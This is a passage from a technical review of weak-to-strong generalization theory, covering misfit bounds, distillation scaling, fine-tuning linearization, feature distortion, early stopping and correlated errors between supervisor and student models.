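This bound is the triangle inequality, which holds for any two models. Under it, a larger misfit allows a larger student error, whereas in Charikar and colleagues' theorem a larger misfit guarantees a larger gain. Both results are correct, because the theorem adds assumptions about how the student came to disagree with the supervisor. Without those assumptions, the bound is never below the supervisor's error, so it can be used to flag a possibly bad student but not to establish a gain.

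| Dataset | Supervisor's training | Student's training | Variance of student's scores | Bound | Blind-spot share of student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Supervised | Supervised | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Supervised | Reinforcement | 0.016 | 0.056 | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Supervised | 0.014 | 0.075 | 0.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 0.088 | 0.194 | 45.7% |
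| HH-RLHF | Supervised | Supervised | 0.025 | 0.086 | 2.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Supervised | Reinforcement | 0.041 | 0.174 | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Supervised | 0.025 | 0.249 | 4.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 0.050 | 0.170 | 7.3% |

Across eight settings, the share of blind-spot errors had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the variance of the student's scores, 0.83 with the bound, and 0.60 with the covariance between the two models' scores. With so few settings, the correlation of 0.60 could be due to chance. Removing the most extreme setting lowered the correlation of 0.93 only to 0.89.

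The definition of a blind-spot error probably explains some of the first correlation. A variance of 0.014 means a standard deviation of about 0.12. If scores centre on 0.5, few can then fall below 0.25, so the student can make few confident errors of any kind. With a variance of 0.088, many more scores fall that low.

The bound combines the misfit with the supervisor's error, so its correlation doesn't show what the misfit contributes. The bound also fails to identify the worst setting on HH-RLHF, where it is highest for a student with 4% blind-spot errors and lower for the student with 16.2%. All the correlations are after-the-fact fits to eight points, and Osooli and colleagues describe their results as exploratory. They suggest using the variance as an early warning, which would require testing it on other models and datasets.

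### When more labels remove the gain

Burns and colleagues predicted in 2023 that with unlimited data, plain training would lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this prediction in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, though in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. They trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters from scratch on up to 512 billion tokens of text. Each student learned to predict another model's probabilities for the next word instead of the actual next word. Some students were larger than the models that supervised them.

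Some of these larger students outperformed their supervisors, but only when training text was limited. With more text, their loss rose again towards the supervisor's. The prediction therefore held at a large scale. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model, a limited range of label counts produces a gain, and they point out that this result matches the upper end of that range. They published their theory after the experiment, so this is an after-the-fact fit. The experiment also doesn't test their formulas for where the range ends.

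The result counts against the explanation that these students couldn't represent their supervisors' errors, because the gain would then have persisted. Early stopping or a shortage of labels could still explain the gain. The experiment can't separate the two because most of these models saw each piece of text only once, so training them longer always meant giving them more labels. Fine-tuning experiments may use far fewer labels than it takes for the gain to disappear. Xu and colleagues, for example, gave their students only 4,000 to 7,000 weak labels.

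Busbridge and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between supervisor and student, which is the misfit in this setting. For a given student, the divergence rose steadily as the supervisor improved, and beyond a certain point, better supervisors produced worse students. A large misfit here meant that the student could not match its supervisor, much as in Charikar and colleagues' experiments where the stronger network taught the weaker one.

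In the same study, the supervisor's size and training data affected the student only through the supervisor's own loss, and nothing else about the supervisor improved the prediction once that loss was known. This leaves little for a measure of overlap to explain. However, these supervisors all had the same basic design and learned from the same collection of web text, so their features probably differed far less than those of the supervisors in Xue and colleagues' experiments.

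Newer evidence suggests that a supervisor's loss is not always enough to predict the student's gain. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on the outputs of supervisors of different sizes. When each supervisor had seen 300 billion tokens, one of the same size as the student improved the student's accuracy on later tasks by 4.3%, compared with 3.5% for a supervisor of 3.8 billion parameters and 2.8% for one of 8 billion. Stopping the 3.8-billion-parameter supervisor's training earlier raised the student's gain to at most 3.6%. That supervisor presumably had the same loss as the 1.7-billion-parameter one at some point in its training, so if only loss mattered, it should have been able to match the 4.3%. The paper concludes that compatibility between the two models matters more than the supervisor's scale. A measure of overlap might predict these results,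 but the paper inferred compatibility from them and did not measure it beforehand.

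## Which assumptions large models break

The proofs make assumptions about the student's features and training, the supervisor's errors, and the data. Large models break most of these assumptions to some degree. The effects range from an extra error term to the loss of the whole guarantee.

| Assumption | Theories that need it | Status in large models |
|---|---|---|
| The representation stays fixed | Charikar and colleagues; Mulgund and Pabbaraju; Xue and colleagues; Li and Cai | Holds for linear heads and roughly for some short, prompted fine-tuning; fails for extensive supervised fine-tuning |
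| The student fits the weak labels as well as its class allows | Charikar and colleagues; Mulgund and Pabbaraju | Usually fails, because training is short |
| The student cannot copy its supervisor | The same two, for a gain above zero | Fails for whole networks with enough labels and time |
| The student can represent the target | The same two | Fails for frozen features; closer to true under full fine-tuning |
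| The supervisor's errors are unrelated to what the student knows | Somerstep and colleagues | Doubtful, because language models share many errors |
| Features are Gaussian, or behave as if they were | Wu and Sahai; Oliveira and Paquette | Inexact, and untested for large language models |
| The loss is squared error | Charikar and colleagues; Xue and colleagues; Li and Cai | Some trends carry over to other losses; the exact formulas do not |

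### Fine-tuning as a linear model

The best argument for a fixed representation is that fine-tuning may change a network only slightly. If training moves the weights a short way from their pretrained values θ₀ to θ, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how the output for x changes with a small change in each weight. Because the approximation is linear in the weight change, the network behaves like a linear head on fixed features, which are these gradients. The inner product of two inputs' gradients is the neural tangent kernel. If a student stayed in this regime, its function class would be convex even under full fine-tuning, which would restore one of the conditions for Charikar and colleagues' inequality.

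Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the approximation on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, with 16 or 64 labelled examples per class. They turned each of 14 tasks into a fill-in-the-blank question. For a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a blank, then compared the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". Regression on the gradient features came close to the accuracy of real fine-tuning on 12 tasks. On eight of those, fine-tuning also behaved roughly linearly. The standard for this was lenient, because the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel counted as fixed even if its entries changed on average by almost twice their original size.

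Xue and colleagues cite this study in support of their fixed-representation theory. But weak-to-strong experiments on classification often replace the model's output layer with a new linear head and use thousands of labels. When Malladi and colleagues used a new head instead of a prompt, regression on gradient features fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning, on tasks where the gap with a prompt was 3 points. The reason, according to their theory, is that linear behaviour arises when the pretrained model can almost do the task already and needs little change, which is not true of a model with a new head.

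Results for larger models are mixed. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared published reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with linear approximations around the models they started from. The KL divergence between model and approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained by supervised fine-tuning. A divergence of 12.7 means the approximation typically gives the model's own outputs about 1/300,000 of the probability that the model gives them. The internal features also changed much more under supervised fine-tuning.

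Teaching a model to reason at length probably changes it more than teaching it one classification task, so these figures may exaggerate the problem for weak-to-strong students. But plain weak-to-strong training is also supervised fine-tuning, and we can't assume it is linear without checking. The linear theories may suit a student that learns from a supervisor's rewards better than one that learns from its labels, though Nguyen and colleagues found that even with rewards, the linear approximation began to fail after long training on hard problems.

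Developers can also make fine-tuning more linear by penalizing the squared distance from the pretrained weights, as Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) did in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. Their upper bound on this distance grows throughout training without the penalty, but levels off at a value proportional to 1/λ when a penalty of strength λ is added.

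They tested this on RoBERTa-base with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. On film-review sentiment, a penalty of 10 reduced the divergence from the linear approximation from 0.54 to 0.43, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 91.2%. A penalty of 50 reduced the divergence to 0.32 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The approximation was still poor, since the divergence of a 90% prediction from a 50% one, KL(0.9‖0.5), is only 0.37. In weak-to-strong training, such a penalty could bring the student closer to the theory and, like a ridge penalty, filter its supervisor's errors.

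Low-rank updates don't make training linear by themselves. Malladi and colleagues proved that LoRA leaves the kernel almost unchanged if the rank is high enough, but only when full fine-tuning would already be close to linear. Researchers still build on the linear approximation. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) treats it as empirically supported for pretrained language models, and *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a check of it on LLaMA-3-8B.

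### Distorted features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed that updating the features can do harm even with true labels. They compared fine-tuning all of an image classifier with training only a linear head. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on new images like the training images and on images from a different source, such as photographs when the training images were sketches.

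| Training method | Similar images | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The explanation starts with a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent changes the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs. The head starts with random weights and adapts to these changing features. Inputs that point in other directions keep their old features, which no longer suit the new head. If the head is already good when full fine-tuning begins, the features change less. On one dataset of animals, the features moved about a twentieth as much when the head was trained first.

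Burns and colleagues' finding that weak labels improved a model's features is consistent with this, because fine-tuning can improve features for inputs like the training data and damage them for others. The misfit theorems don't cover such damage, since they define gain and misfit on the student's training distribution. This matters because weak-to-strong training is meant to prepare for tasks that the supervisor can't label reliably. Kumar and colleagues did not use weak labels, so the size of the effect with weak labels is unknown.

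Theorists have responded in two ways to the fact that large models don't form a fixed, convex class. The first is to show that the qualitative results still hold. Charikar and colleagues found the same relationship between gain and misfit with non-convex heads, and Xue and colleagues' overlap measure still predicted errors when they fine-tuned all of Qwen-7B. Xue and colleagues suggest that features based on the neural tangent kernel might work better than the activations they used. The second is to drop the assumption of convexity. Xu and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't need it, but the residual can be too large for the bound to guarantee a gain.

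### Stopping before the best fit

The misfit inequality applies to a student that has fitted the weak labels as closely as its function class allows. In practice, training often stops well before that point, and the inequality is then no longer guaranteed to hold. Burns and colleagues nevertheless found that stopping early frequently improved the student.

If fine-tuning is close to linear, the ridge and early-stopping theories can apply. But their calculations mostly assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight.

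Malladi and colleagues show that Adam's early updates depend mainly on the signs of the gradients. In the linear regime, this gives a different kernel from gradient descent's, with one of the two gradients replaced by its signs. They also cite a proof that no kernel can describe later training with Adam when each update uses a large batch of examples. The optimizer therefore helps determine whether a student learns the target before its supervisor's errors, and the best stopping time for gradient descent may be wrong for Adam. The choice of optimizer mattered little in their short, prompted runs, where the two optimizers' accuracies were within 4 points of each other.

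Early stopping also doesn't solve the problem of distorted features. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping time that worked best on images unlike the training data, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy on those images, compared with 67.1% for a linear head.

### Able to copy, but slow to learn

A large network can fit almost any set of labels, so a fully fine-tuned student can usually copy its supervisor's labels on the training inputs. Low-rank updates may not prevent this. One of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' configurations trains about 628,000 weights, roughly a hundred times the 4,000 to 7,000 weak labels that Xu and colleagues used. If training is linear and the labelled inputs' gradients are linearly independent, a student with that configuration can fit every label exactly.

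Using the linear approximation to defend the misfit theorems therefore has a drawback. The approximation gives the student a convex class, but that class is so large that the best fit to unlimited weak labels may be a copy of the supervisor, which would leave no misfit and no gain.

Learning speed may limit the student in practice. Under squared error and gradient descent, the time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the kernel's eigenvalue in that direction. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured the kernel on 32 inputs from a grammar task. In one configuration, the largest eigenvalue was at least 11,000 times the smallest, so the slowest direction would take at least 11,000 times as long to learn as the fastest. After realistic training, the student has learned only the faster directions, and its effective class depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as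 on the network.

Whether this produces a gain depends on which directions contain the target. One can measure this with the alignment score

yᵀKy / (‖K‖·‖y‖²)

where K is the kernel matrix, ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and y is the vector of labels. A high score means that the labels lie mostly along fast directions. In a digit-classification experiment, Nguyen and colleagues made some digits rare in pretraining. The rarer these digits were, the lower their alignment score was and the longer the model took to learn them. A student that stops early could therefore miss correct but unfamiliar parts of a task. Calculating the score for the true labels and again for the supervisor's errors would be a direct test of the early-stopping explanation in language models.

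### Features that do not contain the target

No pretrained representation contains a real target exactly, and the shortfall can be large. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments with true labels, a linear head misclassified 8.2% of CIFAR-10 images, while full fine-tuning misclassified 2.7%. On satellite images, the error rates were 50.9% for the linear head and 43.5% for full fine-tuning. The frozen features probably lacked useful information, because the training sets had at least 20,000 images, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

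When realizability fails, the misfit can exceed the gain. Charikar and colleagues account for this with an error term that shrinks as the representation improves, but when the misfit is small, their bound doesn't determine whether the gain is positive or negative.

Updating the features makes realizability more plausible but also makes the supervisor easier to copy, and freezing them does the reverse. Experimenters can choose which assumption to break, but satisfying both on a real task is hard.

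### Errors that models share

Charikar and colleagues' inequality holds for any supervisor, but it guarantees a sizeable gain only if the student can't represent a large part of the supervisor's error. Studies of correlated errors offer indirect evidence about how often this is true.

Simple agreement is a poor measure, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. On questions with two answers, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions even if their errors were independent. A common correction is

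(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

so if these two models agreed on 91% of questions, the corrected score would be 0.5.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how often both models choose the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. This works for multiple-choice questions but not for questions with only two possible answers, where two wrong models always agree. The similarity measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also corrects for accuracy, but it counts agreement on correct answers and uses the models' probabilities.

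According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, errors are substantially more correlated between models that are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Many weak-to-strong experiments pair a small and a large model from one family, including those of Burns and colleagues on GPT-4 models. These experiments may therefore underestimate the gain from an unrelated supervisor of equal accuracy. If errors also converge as models improve, students may have less to correct when their supervisors are better.

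Models from different developers can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Excluding questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the average correlation almost unchanged. Some of the correlation may come from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The three models were also similar in ability, unlike a typical supervisor and student.

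Shared errors don't help the student, whether they come from a feature that both models lack or from a misleading feature that both use. In Li and Cai's formula for projection students, neither kind contributes to the gain.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* provides the most direct evidence, linking greater model similarity to smaller improvements. This suggests that shared errors reduce the gain, but not that they eliminate it. The consequences can be worse for Somerstep and colleagues' refinement method, because shared errors can lead the student to infer the wrong concept.

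### Hard labels and generated text

Assuming Gaussian features is probably the least worrying simplification. Wu, Chen and colleagues' formulas matched measured errors on images of handwritten digits, which are not Gaussian. Similar tests on the features of large language models would show how well the formulas hold there.

The assumption of squared error is a more serious limitation, but there is some evidence that trends predicted under it can hold for other losses, even when the inequalities do not. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues proved their results for squared error and gradient descent but found similar trends with cross-entropy and a variant of Adam, as Xue and colleagues did for their overlap measure.

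The difference matters most for hard labels, which give only the supervisor's chosen answer. If the answers are coded as 0 and 1 and the supervisor is wrong on 30% of inputs, its squared error is 0.30. A student that always outputs 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, a gain of 0.05, without having learned anything. Part of any gain in squared error over hard labels may come from such hedging, so researchers should check accuracy too.

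When misfit is measured by KL divergence, hard labels make the guarantee meaningless. A supervisor that assigns probability 0 to the correct class has infinite cross-entropy. The misfit KL(S‖W) is also infinite if the student gives that class any probability, so the inequality subtracts infinity from infinity. Using the supervisor's full probabilities avoids the problem in classification, but a weak model that writes text often supplies only one sampled reply per prompt.

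Generating text adds a further difficulty because choosing the next word is a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes. With c = 50,000 possible words and k = 100 heads, the √(c/k) error term in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem is about 22, before multiplying by the constants.

The inputs also change after training. A student trained on its supervisor's replies learns to continue text the supervisor wrote, but in use it continues its own. Misfit on the supervisor's text may therefore be a poor predictor of the gain on the student's text. Methods that train on the student's own text, such as the one in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, reduce this mismatch, but the inequality still doesn't cover them because the distribution of inputs changes as the student learns.
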